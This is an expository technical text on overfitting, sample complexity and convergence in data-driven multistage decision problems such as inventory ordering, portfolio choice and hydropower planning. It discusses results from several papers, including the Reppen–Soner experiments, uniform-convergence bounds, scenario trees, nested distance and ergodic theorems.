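In *Dynamic optimization with side information*, Bertsimas, McCord and Sturt (2019) consider a fashion retailer that knows a new item's brand, style and colour and gives more weight to similar past items. For a single decision, minimising the weighted average cost leads to nearly optimal choices as data accumulate, under certain conditions. With two or more periods, it generally produces anticipative rules, and they warn that this overfitting can make the method unsuitable "even in the presence of big data". The retailer bases its first order on many similar items, but after the first week the rule can respond to the exact number sold, and only one past item may have sold that number. The warning concerns rules of any form, so it doesn't apply to a retailer who considers only (s, S) policies, for example.

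Real problems may not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. Before the first disturbance arrives, all histories look the same, so the policy must make the same first decision for all of them. Reppen and Soner's two examples fix that decision in advance. A charge per delivery makes the cost discontinuous, which breaks step 5, but the first four steps still work if the policy class contains the memorising policy.

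Whole-unit demands also repeat. Reppen and Soner group histories that share a value, and show that a rich class can still do as well on the record as a planner who knows only which group a history belongs to. Suppose a thousand past products share ten preorder figures, with a hundred products to each. The producer does best on the record by memorising the average for each figure, which gives a historical cost of about 15.84 and an expected cost of about 16.16, so very little overfitting is possible. Repetition limits overfitting less when the policy looks further back. If a shop sells between zero and nine units a day, yesterday's demand has ten possible values, but the demands of the past ten days have ten billion possible combinations.

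### How soon the problem appears

The theorem describes a limit that nobody reaches in practice, so Reppen and Soner ran experiments, first posted in November 2020 and revised in September 2022. An investor holds an equal mix of $d$ stocks for one period, sees their returns, and then chooses how much of each to hold for a second period. In the second period the stocks move together in fixed proportions, driven by one normal random number with mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.44. Because that number is independent of the first-period returns, the best policy ignores them and always holds the same portfolio. Any reaction to them is overfitting.

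The policy was a neural network with three hidden layers of ten units. In the basic experiment it trained on 100,000 simulated histories, and training stopped as soon as performance on separate data got worse. Reppen and Soner measured performance by the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum the investor would value as highly as the gamble, and compared it with the best policy's certainty equivalent on the same data.

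| Stocks | Histories | Training | Against the best policy, on the record | Against the best policy, on new data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | stopped early | +0.5% | −0.9% | 1.5 |
| 40 | 100,000 | stopped early | +3.7% | −4.2% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 100,000 | stopped early | +10.1% | −13.5% | 23.7 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 passes | +25.8% | −85.7% | 111.6 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 200 passes | +30.3% | −285.6% | 315.9 |
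| 100 | 250,000 | stopped early | +4.4% | −5.6% | 10.0 |
| 100 | 500,000 | stopped early | +2.4% | −2.9% | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | stopped early | +1.1% | −1.3% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | stopped early | +0.5% | −0.6% | 1.1 |

With ten stocks, the network did about 1.5 percentage points better on the historical data than on new data. With a hundred stocks, the difference was about 24 points, even with early stopping. Without early stopping, training for 200 passes through the historical data left the investor worse off on average than never investing. The 15 runs behind that average varied widely (the standard deviation of the difference was 540 points), so a few disastrous runs probably account for much of it.

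A network for more stocks has more inputs and outputs, and therefore more parameters. To separate the effect of the parameters from that of the stocks, Reppen and Soner widened the first layer of the networks for fewer stocks until they had as many parameters as the one for a hundred. The difference was then 4.2 points with 10 stocks, 15.3 with 40 and 21.7 with 70. So the extra parameters do increase the difference, but most of the effect comes from the number of stocks. Their explanation is that histories described by more numbers lie further apart and are easier to distinguish.

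These networks were nowhere near the theorem's limit. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, three layers of ten units have only about 2,300 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise 100,000 histories. In the five early-stopped runs with a hundred stocks, the difference also shrinks almost exactly in inverse proportion to the number of histories, as Iyengar, Lam and Wang's correction predicts for ordinary estimation error. The experiments show that a small network can pick up a harmful amount of false foresight long before it can memorise the histories, and that adding histories corrects this when the network stays the same size.

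Reppen, Soner and Tissot-Daguette (2022), in *Deep Stochastic Optimization in Finance*, conclude that the lowest cost a policy can reach on a fixed historical data set is almost always below the true optimum, and that large networks will eventually drift towards that lower cost. This problem disappears when a trusted model can simulate new histories throughout training.

Baros and colleagues repeated the portfolio problem with ten stocks and much smaller records. Without a complexity penalty, the gap between performance on the record and on new data was extremely large at every network width and record size they tried. With ten histories, some errors were as large as $2^{200}$, although the utility of an investor who ends with positive wealth lies between 0 and 1. Errors were still unreasonably large with 1,000 histories.

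Their second problem was steering a craft past a round obstacle in fifty steps, using 100 recorded wind histories. Here the unpenalised policy did much less damage, though it did hit the obstacle under a new wind. Reppen and Soner credit early stopping for this. Another likely reason is that the policy chose only a compass heading at fixed speed, which limited how extreme its decisions could be. An investor who can borrow without limit can make arbitrarily large bets. With one stock, they point out, a policy that has memorised the record bets on a rise or a fall according to what happened next, and the larger the bets, the closer the historical utility comes to its maximum. On new data, these bets are as good as random.

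### Can a large network memorise harmlessly?

Very large neural networks often fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well, which suggests that memorising the record may do no harm. Reppen and Soner reply that dynamic decisions are different, because overfitting there breaks the requirement that decisions depend only on available information. Their argument does not rule out harmless memorisation in their own production example. With a squared penalty, as they note, that example is the ordinary statistical problem of predicting total demand from first demand, so whatever is true of prediction also applies to it.

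In prediction, memorising can be harmless. Suppose a policy produces $Z_1+10$ everywhere except within a millionth of a unit of a recorded first demand, where it produces the memorised quantity. Its historical cost is 0 and its expected cost is practically 16, the best possible. The policy that copies the closest product also has a historical cost of 0, but its expected cost is 32. Historical cost doesn't distinguish the two policies, so the expected cost depends on how the fitting method fills the space between recorded points. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes the same distinction in terms of information. All methods that fit the record perfectly store the same amount of noise, and the harmless ones express none of it at new inputs.

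*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by what happens to their error as data accumulate. A benign method approaches the lowest possible error, a tempered one settles at a constant level above it, and a catastrophic one ends up with unlimited error or does no better than guessing. Copying the nearest example is tempered, as in the production example. *Overfitting or perfect fitting* (2018) notes that this method's classification error is eventually at most twice the lowest possible, but that it is no use for predicting quantities when the noise is substantial.

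Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers on deliberately mislabelled pictures and found that networks trained to a perfect fit were tempered too, and that more data did not remove the damage. Networks that stopped training early were benign. Some methods fit the data perfectly and remain benign, but many of the proofs require more input dimensions than examples, and a shop with years of records and a handful of measurements has far more examples than dimensions.

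Decision problems add a difficulty that the prediction results do not cover. In the one-day ordering problem, demand is uniform between 0 and 1, and shortages cost nine times as much as leftovers. Suppose the order can depend on the morning's temperature, which has nothing to do with demand. The clairvoyant's order each day equals that day's demand, so an owner who copies it from the recorded day with the closest temperature will pay 1.67 on average. A benign method for predicting quantities does better because, between recorded points, it in effect averages many nearby values. But the average of the clairvoyant's orders is 0.5, which costs 1.25, while the best order, 0.9, costs 0.45. Averaging removes the noise but still gives the wrong answer, because the best order isn't the mean demand. This problem did not show up in the production example because the penalty there was squared.

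The owner can average costs instead of orders, by calculating what each possible order would have cost on days with similar temperatures and choosing the order with the lowest average cost. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, found a similar division in one-step problems where the data show only the outcome of the action taken. Methods that predicted the value of each action and then chose the best generalised as well as large models do in ordinary prediction, but methods that optimised the policy directly did not. The paper attributes this to the direct objective's dependence on which action the data happened to include. Replay shows the cost of every action, so that cause is absent, and the result is only indirect evidence about policies optimised by replay.

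Even averaging may not help an investor who can place bets of any size. The clairvoyant's bet has no finite size, so a method that could otherwise fit the data exactly without harm has no value to fit, and a network that trains for longer makes larger bets.

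## How much data is enough when there are many separate histories?

Reppen and Soner proved that overfitting vanishes as the number of histories grows to infinity, provided the policy class stays fixed and is not too complex. But an owner with twenty yearly histories wants to know how much worse the chosen rule is likely to do than the best rule in the class, and whether a longer horizon or a richer class widens that gap.

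### Controlling every gap at once

Because the record tends to flatter $\hat\pi$, a guarantee for one policy fixed in advance is not enough. The usual way out is to control the gaps of all the policies together, which statisticians call *uniform convergence*. Write

$$G=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big[C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big]$$

for the largest generalisation gap in the class. The average estimation error is at most the average gap of the chosen policy, as the three-bracket identity showed earlier, and no policy's gap exceeds $G$. Therefore

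$$\mathbb E\big[C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)\big]\le\mathbb E[G].$$

A bound on $G$ is also useful when the owner's search misses the true minimum, because $C(\pi)\le\hat C(\pi)+G$ holds for every policy in the class, regardless of how the owner found it.

Suppose the class has $M$ policies and the average daily cost always lies within a range of width $B$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, puts the chance that the record flatters one fixed policy by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2/B^2}$. The chance that it flatters at least one of the $M$ policies that much is at most $M$ times larger. The corresponding bound on the average is

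$$\mathbb E[G]\le B\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{2N}} .$$

The number of histories needed grows only logarithmically with the number of policies. If costs span a range of 10 and the owner can tolerate an average gap of 0.5, a thousand policies require about 1,400 histories and a million require about 2,800.

These figures are pessimistic. In the earlier example with 25 yearly histories and a thousand equally good policies, the best-looking policy appeared 0.65 a day cheaper than it was. The costs there were normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the same argument applied to normal errors gives 0.74. If we know only that costs lie within a range of 10, it gives 3.7. Most of the overestimate therefore comes from not knowing how variable the costs are. The bound also ignores correlation between the policies' errors, and that correlation makes the true gap smaller still.

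The formula also shows how much more data is needed when a policy can respond to everything that has happened. Suppose demand can take $k$ values each day and the owner can choose among $a$ order sizes. A fully flexible policy needs one order for the first morning, one for each of the $k$ demands that might follow, one for each of the $k^2$ possible two-day sequences, and so on. Stock adds no further situations, because it follows from past demands and the policy's own orders. There are therefore $n=(k^T-1)/(k-1)$ situations and $a^n$ policies, so $\ln M=n\ln a$. The table assumes ten possible demands, ten possible orders and the same cost range and tolerance as before.

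| Policy class | Number of policies | Histories the bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| (s, S) rules in whole units from 0 to 20 | 231 | 1,100 |
| Any rule over 2 days | $10^{11}$ | 5,100 |
| Any rule over 4 days | $10^{1{,}111}$ | 510,000 |
| Any rule over 6 days | $10^{111{,}111}$ | 51 million |

Each extra day multiplies the data needed for unrestricted rules by about ten, while the first row stays the same for any number of days. This growth is not just an artefact of a crude bound. If demand can depend on its past in any way, an owner on the sixth morning needs to know what tends to follow each of 100,000 possible five-day sequences, and data on one sequence doesn't help with another.

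### Fitting random signs

Counting fails when the class is infinite, as it is when $S$ can be any real number. *Rademacher complexity* replaces the count with a test of how well the class can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each history, let $\sigma_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ accordingly, and look for the policy whose costs line up best with the signs:

$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(\pi,\mathbf d_i)\Big].$$

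The average largest gap is then at most $2\,\mathbb E[\mathfrak R]$. The proof uses a second, imaginary record of the same size from the same source. A policy's expected cost is the expectation of its average cost on this second record, so the average largest gap is at most the average largest difference between a policy's average costs on the two records. Swapping the $i$-th histories of the two records leaves the probabilities unchanged but flips the sign of one term in the difference, so we can give the terms random signs without changing the average largest difference. Splitting the difference into two parts, one for each record, gives the factor 2.

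A class with one policy has complexity zero, because the random signs average out. At the other extreme is a class that can produce any cost between 0 and 1 on each history separately. Some policy in this class has cost 1 wherever the sign is $+1$ and cost 0 elsewhere, so $\mathfrak R=\tfrac12$ for every $N$. The bound on the gap is then 1, the entire range of costs, however much data there is. The memorising policies of the previous section belong to classes of this kind. Reppen and Soner use the same complexity measure to prove their convergence result for a fixed class.

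Computing $\mathfrak R$ exactly is generally intractable, so theorists often bound it by counting the patterns of high and low cost that the policies can produce across histories. A class *shatters* a set of histories if we can assign each history a cost threshold such that, for every subset, some policy's cost exceeds the threshold on exactly the histories in that subset. The *pseudo-dimension* $D$ of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter, and $\mathfrak R$ is on average at most a constant times $B\sqrt{D/N}$.

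### Two rates, $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/N$

These bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as many histories. In the one-day ordering problem, the excess cost fell faster. It was close to $0.45/N$, so doubling the data halved it.

Both rates are correct. To see where the slow one comes from, suppose an owner compares two rules, and the difference between their costs has a standard deviation of 1 across histories. With $N$ histories, the estimated difference has a standard error of $1/\sqrt N$. If the true difference is also $1/\sqrt N$, the owner chooses the wrong rule 16% of the time and loses $0.16/\sqrt N$ on average. For every $N$, some source of histories causes a loss of this order, so no guarantee that covers all sources can shrink faster. But when the true difference is fixed and nonzero, mistakes become very rare as $N$ grows.

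The fast rate requires an expected cost that curves smoothly upwards around a single best setting. The chosen order differs from the best order by about $1/\sqrt N$, and near the minimum the excess cost grows with the square of that difference, so it is of order $1/N$. Shapiro (2019), in *Computational complexity of stochastic programs*, gives the same two rates for stochastic approximation, a method that adjusts the decision a little after each observation. The excess cost falls like $1/N$ when the expected cost is smooth and strongly curved, and like $1/\sqrt N$ for convex costs in general. He adds that the method with the faster rate is very sensitive to the choice of step size.

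Bounding $G$ cannot give the fast $1/N$ rate, because once a class contains two policies whose errors differ, the larger of their gaps is typically of order $1/\sqrt N$, even if the owner would never choose either policy. A proof of the fast rate has to consider only policies near the best one, whose costs on each history are nearly the same as the best policy's. The constant in that rate also depends on the curvature, which the owner doesn't know. The fast rate applies only to the quality of the chosen policy, and the forecast of its cost stays noisy. With 100 past demands in the ordering example, the chosen order costs 0.005 more than the best order on average, but the historical cost of even a fixed order has a standard error of 0.026.

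### Inventory rules over a long horizon

Xie and colleagues show that, for the standard inventory rules, the largest gap hardly grows with the number of days $T$, even though a longer history gives a policy more chances to go wrong. This holds however demand depends on its own past, as long as demand is bounded and the $N$ histories are independent. The cost is an average per period, so a loss of 0.1 a day still adds up to more money over more days.

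| Policy class | Adjustable numbers | Average largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| One order-up-to level $S$ | 1 | of order $\sqrt{1/N}$ |
| (s, S) rule | 2 | at most of order $\sqrt{\log T/N}$ |
| A separate level for each day, no delivery charge | $T$ | of order $\sqrt{1/N}$ |

Surprisingly, the last two rows show a dependence on the horizon for the rule with two numbers but not for the rule with $T$ numbers.

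A policy with a single level $S$ is the easiest case. On any given history, the cost is a convex function of $S$, so the levels that keep the cost below a threshold form one interval. With $m$ histories, these intervals have $2m$ endpoints. As $S$ rises, the set of histories with low cost changes only at these endpoints, so at most $2m+1$ different patterns occur. Shattering $m$ histories requires $2^m$ patterns. Shattering three histories therefore requires eight patterns, but at most seven can occur, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 2 for every $T$.

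For an (s, S) rule, the distance $\Delta=S-s$ alone determines the delivery dates, and for fixed dates the cost is again convex in $S$. The dates change only when $\Delta$ crosses the total demand of some run of consecutive days. In the six-day example, the fourth delivery appeared once $\Delta$ fell below 4, the demand on day three. A history of $T$ days has $T(T+1)/2$ such runs, so for $m$ histories the values of $\Delta$ fall into at most $mT(T+1)/2+1$ groups, each with at most $2m+1$ patterns. Shattering $m$ histories requires $2^m$ patterns, which limits $m$ to at most 22 when $T=100$ and 37 when $T=10{,}000$, so the limit grows logarithmically with $T$.

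The logarithm is nearly unavoidable for this kind of argument. Xie and colleagues build demand sequences with a run of ones whose length depends on a product of prime numbers, so that a rule's cost depends on whether $\Delta$ divides the product. With a horizon of $T$, they can shatter about $\log T/\log\log T$ such sequences, and the largest gap grows accordingly. This gives a lower bound on the worst gap in the class for an artificial source, but leaves open whether the rule that empirical optimisation picks loses more over longer horizons.

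Restricting $s$ and $S$ to a grid of $M\times M$ values would give a bound of order $\sqrt{\log M/N}$, which does not depend on $T$. But for every grid there is a demand distribution under which the best grid rule is worse than the best (s, S) rule by at least a fixed amount. This problem does not arise when demand comes in whole units, which is why the first row of the earlier table did not depend on the number of days.

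With a separate level for each day, the pseudo-dimension is at least of order $T$, so the bound it gives is no better than $\sqrt{T/N}$. This is because, given $T$ histories that each have high demand on a different day, the owner can make any subset of them expensive by matching or missing each peak. Xie and colleagues therefore require a margin, counting a history only if the policy's value is at least $\gamma$ above or below that history's threshold. They apply this to the stock on a given day, because a day's cost is a simple function of its stock and its demand. The argument below assumes immediate delivery, and levels and demands between 0 and 1.

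1. Suppose a set of $m$ histories can be shattered with margin $\gamma$. Then for each history $i$ some list of levels leaves high stock on day $T$ under that history and low stock under all the others.
2. Let $t_i$ be the last day on which this list triggers an order under history $i$. The stock on day $T$ is the level on day $t_i$ minus the demand since then.
3. Under any other history $j$, the same list also guarantees at least that level on day $t_i$, and later orders can only add to the stock. If the stock on day $T$ is nevertheless lower, demand since $t_i$ must have been higher. After an adjustment for the thresholds, it is higher by at least $2\gamma$.
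4. Sort the histories from the latest $t_i$ to the earliest. Looking further back can only add demand, so the adjusted demand since the last reorder rises by at least $2\gamma$ from each history to the next.
5. That demand cannot exceed 1, because a larger amount would have emptied the shelf and triggered another order. Only a limited number of steps of size $2\gamma$ fit.

The general upper bound, which allows for delivery delays, is $2/\gamma+1$ histories. With a margin $\gamma$ of a tenth of the stock range, that is 21 histories, however long the horizon. In effect, each order removes the influence of earlier levels, so a list of 365 levels never acts as 365 separate adjustments to one day's stock.

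The proof requires that deliveries have no fixed charge. With a charge, a tiny change in one level can alter the whole sequence of deliveries, and Xie and colleagues construct a case in which the corresponding measure of complexity grows in proportion to $T$. They argue that leaving out the charge is reasonable when a shop orders every period, since it then pays the charge regardless.

### Earlier bounds and a simulation

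Earlier guarantees for time-varying levels all required more histories as the horizon $T$ grew. Converted to the same average-cost scale, the guarantee of Levi and colleagues (2007) requires on the order of $T^5\log T/\varepsilon^2$ histories for an error of $\varepsilon$, and that of Qin and colleagues (2023) requires $T/\varepsilon^2$. Both assume that demand is independent from day to day. General results from stochastic optimisation also require $T/\varepsilon^2$ but allow any dependence. Xie and colleagues need only $1/\varepsilon^2$. The older inventory proofs estimate each day's demand distribution and then track how the errors accumulate backwards through the horizon. Xie and colleagues' proof avoids this accumulation. The general results cover far more problems than inventory, so they could not have used the last-reorder argument.

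The simulation matters because none of these rates gives a usable number. The guarantee for time-varying levels is a constant times $(L+1)U\sqrt{1/N}$, where $L$ is the delivery delay and $U$ the largest possible demand, and the constant in the proof isn't chosen to be small.

Xie and colleagues fixed the record at $N=20$ histories and varied the horizon $T$ over 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 days. Demand was independent from day to day, with a mean (between 5 and 15) and spread that differed each day, and was rounded to whole units from 0 to 20. Shortages cost nine times as much as leftovers, and deliveries carried no charge. For all three classes, the estimation error as a share of the optimal cost did not rise with $T$. It was largest for the time-varying levels and smallest for the single level. At $T=1$, where the two coincide, the chosen rule cost 2.9% more than the optimum. Xie and colleagues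 reported that regret increased by only about 8% from $T=1$ to $T=100$.

The experiment supports the claim about time-varying levels quite well, at a record size that real shops might have, but it is weaker evidence on the other points. Its demand was independent over time, whereas the theorem's main advantage is that it allows dependence. Whole-unit demand removes the $\log T$ term from the bound for (s, S) rules, so the experiment could not have detected that term. The comparison between policy classes also depends on approximation error as well as estimation error. A richer class has less approximation error, so it overtakes a simpler one once the record is long enough.

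### Why scenario trees need so many samples

Planners who want the best policy of any kind often build a *scenario tree*. The computer draws several possible values of the next disturbance, then, for each of those, several values of the one after, and so on to the last stage. The planner then finds the best decision at every branching point. Because several futures follow each point, the planner cannot tailor the decision there to any one of them, which prevents the false foresight described in the previous section.

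The number of scenarios needed grows exponentially with the number of stages. If a sampling error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws at each branching, a problem with $T$ stages takes about $\varepsilon^{-2(T-1)}$ scenarios, the growth Shapiro reports. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 then needs 100 scenarios with two stages, 10,000 with three and 100 million with five. Shapiro and Nemirovski (2005) concluded in *On complexity of stochastic programming problems* that sampling can solve two-stage linear problems to reasonable accuracy, but that problems with more stages are in general intractable.

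This is the same exponential growth as in the table of unrestricted rules, for a similar reason. It is consistent with the inventory results, which compare the chosen rule only with the best in a small class and do not measure how far that class is from the overall optimum.

Shapiro describes a planning problem for Brazil's hydropower system with 120 monthly stages. A tree with just two branches a month would have $2^{119}$ scenarios. The planners model the random part of inflows as independent from month to month, so all the branching points in a month can share one set of draws. The algorithm approximates future costs instead of listing scenarios. When Shapiro and his collaborators repeated the exercise with 20 different sets of draws, the standard deviation of the resulting policies' average costs was about 4% of their mean. That variation is tolerable, but it measures only how much the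 answer depends on the draws.

A weaker assumption is that the next disturbance depends only on the current one (the Markov property). *Sample Complexity of Data-driven Multistage Stochastic Programming under Markovian Uncertainty* (Park and Hanasusanto, 2024) uses it to build a tree from two independent long histories, estimating what comes next by averaging over past moments with similar disturbances. The length of history needed grows like $T^{p+3}\varepsilon^{-(p+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of stages, $\varepsilon$ is the error and $p$ is the number of quantities in the disturbance. For a single quantity, such as one river's inflow, halving the error takes eight times the data at any horizon. In a twelve-stage scenario tree, halving the error would take about four million times as many scenarios. The factor for the Markov method depends on the number of quantities instead of the number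 of stages, and with $p=10$ it is 4,096.

### When the record converges but the answer does not

A scenario tree requires drawing many continuations from the same point, and a record of separate histories normally contains only one. Even an unlimited number of histories does not solve this problem. *Convergence of the Smoothed Empirical Process in Nested Distance* (Pflug and Pichler, 2015) gives a small example. Two numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The planner sees the first and predicts the second, aiming to minimise the expected absolute error. The best prediction is always one half, and the expected error is 1/4. The *empirical distribution* gives each of the $n$ recorded pairs probability $1/n$. Under this distribution, as in the production problem, the first number determines the second, so the minimum expected error is 0 for every $n$.

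*Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues, 2020) has an example that can be read as a purchase. A buyer must buy one unit today, tomorrow or the day after, and the price is a random walk starting at 0 with daily changes of standard deviation 1. No timing rule has an expected price below 0. Under the empirical distribution, however, tomorrow's price identifies the price of the day after, so as data accumulate the best rule appears to buy at an average price of $-0.40$ or less.

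The empirical distribution does converge to the true one in the usual sense, which is measured by the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing the histories of one distribution with those of the other. It ignores when information arrives. Suppose that under the first source the opening value is always 0.5, followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second source is the same, except that the opening value is 0.499 before a 0 and 0.501 before a 1. Pairing histories with the same ending puts the sources 0.001 apart, yet someone who sees the opening value and bets on the final one has no information under the first source and perfect information under the second.

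Pflug and Pichler's *nested distance*, which they set out in *A Distance for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Models*, repairs the yardstick by forbidding the pairing to look ahead. At every stage, the histories must be paired using only what has happened so far. For two stages and sources $\mu$ and $\nu$ it is

$$\inf_{\gamma}\int\Big(|x_1-y_1|+W(\mu_{x_1},\nu_{y_1})\Big)\,d\gamma(x_1,y_1),$$

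where $\gamma$ pairs the first values, $\mu_{x_1}$ is the distribution of the second value given the first, and $W$ is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. In the example the first term is 0.001. The second is 0.5, because turning an even chance of 0 or 1 into a certain 1 means moving half the probability by one unit. The nested distance is 0.501.

If the cost is convex in the decisions and changes by at most $\lambda$ times the change in the disturbances, the optimal costs under two sources differ by at most $\lambda$ times the nested distance between them. In the prediction example, $\lambda=1$ and the optimal costs always differ by 1/4, so the nested distance between the empirical and true distributions is at least 1/4, however long the record is.

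### Making histories share a past

The remedy is to perturb or round the recorded values until histories overlap. Pflug and Pichler add a little random noise to each path, so that paths with similar pasts can continue differently. Backhoff and colleagues instead divide the range of the disturbance into cells and move every recorded value to the centre of its cell. They call the result the *adapted empirical measure*. With $N$ histories of $T$ values between 0 and 1, the cells are about $N^{-1/(T+1)}$ wide.

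In the prediction example, 1,000 recorded pairs give ten cells of width 0.1, so about 100 pairs fall in each cell of the first number. The planner must choose one prediction for all of them, as with the products that shared a preorder figure. The optimal cost on the adjusted record is then about 0.246 instead of 0, close to the true value of 0.25.

Backhoff and colleagues prove that the nested distance between the adapted empirical measure and the true source always tends to zero as the number of histories $N$ grows. If small changes in the past have only small effects on the distribution of what follows, the average distance over $T$ stages is at most a constant times $N^{-1/(T+1)}$ for one quantity per stage, and $N^{-1/(dT)}$ for $d\ge3$ quantities. For $d\ge3$, the plain empirical distribution converges at the same rate in the ordinary Wasserstein distance, so respecting the order of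 information does not slow the rate. But convergence is slow. Halving the bound for one quantity requires 64 times as many histories with five stages and 8,192 times as many with twelve.

For Markov sources, a modified version that groups histories only by their latest value has a bound that shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$ for one quantity, and the exponent no longer depends on the number of stages. As before, halving the bound takes eight times the data.

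These are worst-case rates over all problems with well-behaved costs. An owner who only wants a good order-up-to level doesn't need to estimate the whole process that accurately, and can replay the record without blurring it. Blurring matters when the policy class is rich enough to include policies that can respond differently to each history.

### A case where more data changed little

Every guarantee so far improves with more histories, but a hedging experiment from October 2026 showed almost no improvement. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to hedge a stock option with 63 daily trades, aiming to minimise the average loss in the worst 0.1% of outcomes. They simulated price paths from a model with occasional price jumps, trained on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths, and tested each policy on 100,000 new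 ones. The distributions of hedging errors were much the same at all four training sizes. The errors also did not improve steadily with more training data on 3,000 further paths, selected because the option ended with an extreme payoff.

If estimation error had been the main problem, eight times as much data should have cut it by a factor of nearly three at the slow rate and eight at the fast rate. Most likely, estimation error was already small with 50,000 paths compared with other sources of error, such as imperfect training or the limits of the network. The network had three inputs and just under 10,000 parameters, and training switched off half its units at random to discourage overfitting. In Reppen and Soner's experiments, by contrast, the inputs were the returns of up to a hundred stocks, and extra histories helped a great deal.

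Any shortage of data should show most clearly on the extreme paths, because the worst 0.1% of 50,000 training paths is only 50 paths. Even there, the way the training objective estimated the tail mattered more than the number of paths over this range. At all four sizes, policies trained with a fitted curve for the tail of the loss distribution had smaller errors on the extreme paths than policies trained on the raw worst cases.

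The experiment is consistent with the bounds, which are upper limits and allow the error to be small from the start. It doesn't show that data are unimportant, because even its smallest training set had 50,000 independent paths from a known model, whereas a century of daily prices contains only about 400 separate stretches of 63 trading days.

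## What does ergodicity guarantee when there is only one history?

The bounds for separate histories are of little use to a dam operator, who has only one river's record. The operator has to average over time instead, and the *ergodic theorem* gives conditions under which such averages approach expected values.

### The ergodic theorem for one fixed policy

Suppose the disturbances $d_t$ come from a stationary ergodic process, and let $f$ be any function of the disturbances up to today whose expected absolute value is finite. Then with probability one

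$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(d_t,d_{t-1},\dots)\;\to\;\mathbb E\big[f(d_t,d_{t-1},\dots)\big].$$

To learn about a policy, we need $f$ to be its cost on day $t$. This is easy for a base-stock rule with immediate delivery, because every day begins at level $S$, so the holding and shortage cost depends only on that day's demand. The average cost along one history therefore converges to the long-run expected cost.

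With an (s, S) rule, today's stock also depends on the opening stock and on every demand since. If two shops open with different stocks but follow the same rule and face the same customers, then once they order on the same morning, both hold $S$ units and their stocks stay identical. Irregular demand usually makes this happen eventually, after which the opening stock no longer matters and the theorem applies. Similarly, a reservoir's opening level stops mattering once the reservoir has filled up, although a very large one may take decades to fill.

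Stock may not be ergodic even when demand is, because under some policies the effect of the starting stock never fades. Suppose demand alternates between 3 and 7, starting with 3, and the owner orders 5 units every day. A shop that opens empty ends its days with 2, 0, 2, 0 units and pays an average holding cost of 1 a day. A shop that opens with 10 units ends its days with 12, 10, 12, 10 and pays an average of 11 a day. The same policy would do worse if demand were independent from day to day with a mean of 5, because the stock would wander further and further from zero and the average cost would never settle.

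### From one policy to the best of many

By the ergodic theorem, each policy's historical cost gets close to its expected cost once the record is long enough, but the length required depends on the policy. There may be no single length that is enough for every policy in the class.

If demand never repeats and the policy class is rich enough to memorise the data, some rule in the class matches the clairvoyant on almost all of a 100-day record. If the owner keeps using that rule, its average cost rises to its true long-run level, by the ergodic theorem. But if the owner optimises again after 1,000 days, the result will be a new rule that has memorised all 1,000.

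The owner again needs uniform convergence. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*, proved that ergodicity is enough for this if the class is simple. Their basic result concerns classes of sets, or equivalently of yes-or-no rules, and measures complexity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can shatter. If a countable class has finite VC dimension, the observed frequencies of its sets converge uniformly to their probabilities for every stationary ergodic process.

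Their extension of the result to families of functions covers base-stock rules. For any threshold, the demands that keep a day's cost below it form an interval whose length is the same for every $S$, and such intervals cannot shatter three points. So if mean demand is finite, the historical costs of any countable set of base-stock levels up to some maximum, such as those a computer can store, converge uniformly, however demand depends on its past. The argument does not carry over directly to (s, S) rules, where a day's cost depends on a long stretch of earlier demand. *An Ergodic Theorem for Stochastic Programming Problems* reaches the same end by extending to stationary processes the law of large numbers that usually justifies optimising over a sample.

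Adams and Nobel also give an example, which they call somewhat pathological, where an uncountable family fails. A hand on a dial starts at a random position and moves by the same irrational fraction of a turn each day. For every possible start, take the set of all positions that the hand ever visits. Any two of these sets are either identical or disjoint, so the family cannot shatter even two points, and its VC dimension is one. Each set has probability zero. Yet the recorded positions all lie in one of them, so the observed frequency of that set is 1 on every record, however long. This could not happen with independent draws from the dial, because no two draws would fall in the same set.

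### Why there is no general rate

Even when the whole class converges, convergence may take arbitrarily long. In the example of the shop and the railway station, suppose now that the neighbourhood switches between a boom, with demand around 8 a day, and a slump, with demand around 3. The probability of a switch is 1 in 10,000 each day, so a boom or slump lasts 27 years on average. Unlike the version with a single coin toss, this process is ergodic, and its long-run mean is 5.5. But a ten-year record has a 69% chance of containing no switch, in which case its average will be close to 8 or to 3. The rarer the switches, the longer the record must be, without limit, so no record length is enough for every ergodic source.

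A stronger theorem, usually credited to Krengel, shows that even for a fixed process, no convergence rate holds for every function of it. *Fluctuation bounds for ergodic averages of amenable groups* (2019) sketches the proof, which builds an event of probability one half through ever smaller modifications, so that its observed frequency approaches one half more slowly than any rate chosen in advance. Ryzhikov (2025), in *Slow convergence almost everywhere of ergodic averages*, generalised this with events that the process rarely enters or leaves, much like the booms and slumps above. The average can stay away from its limit for arbitrarily long stretches.

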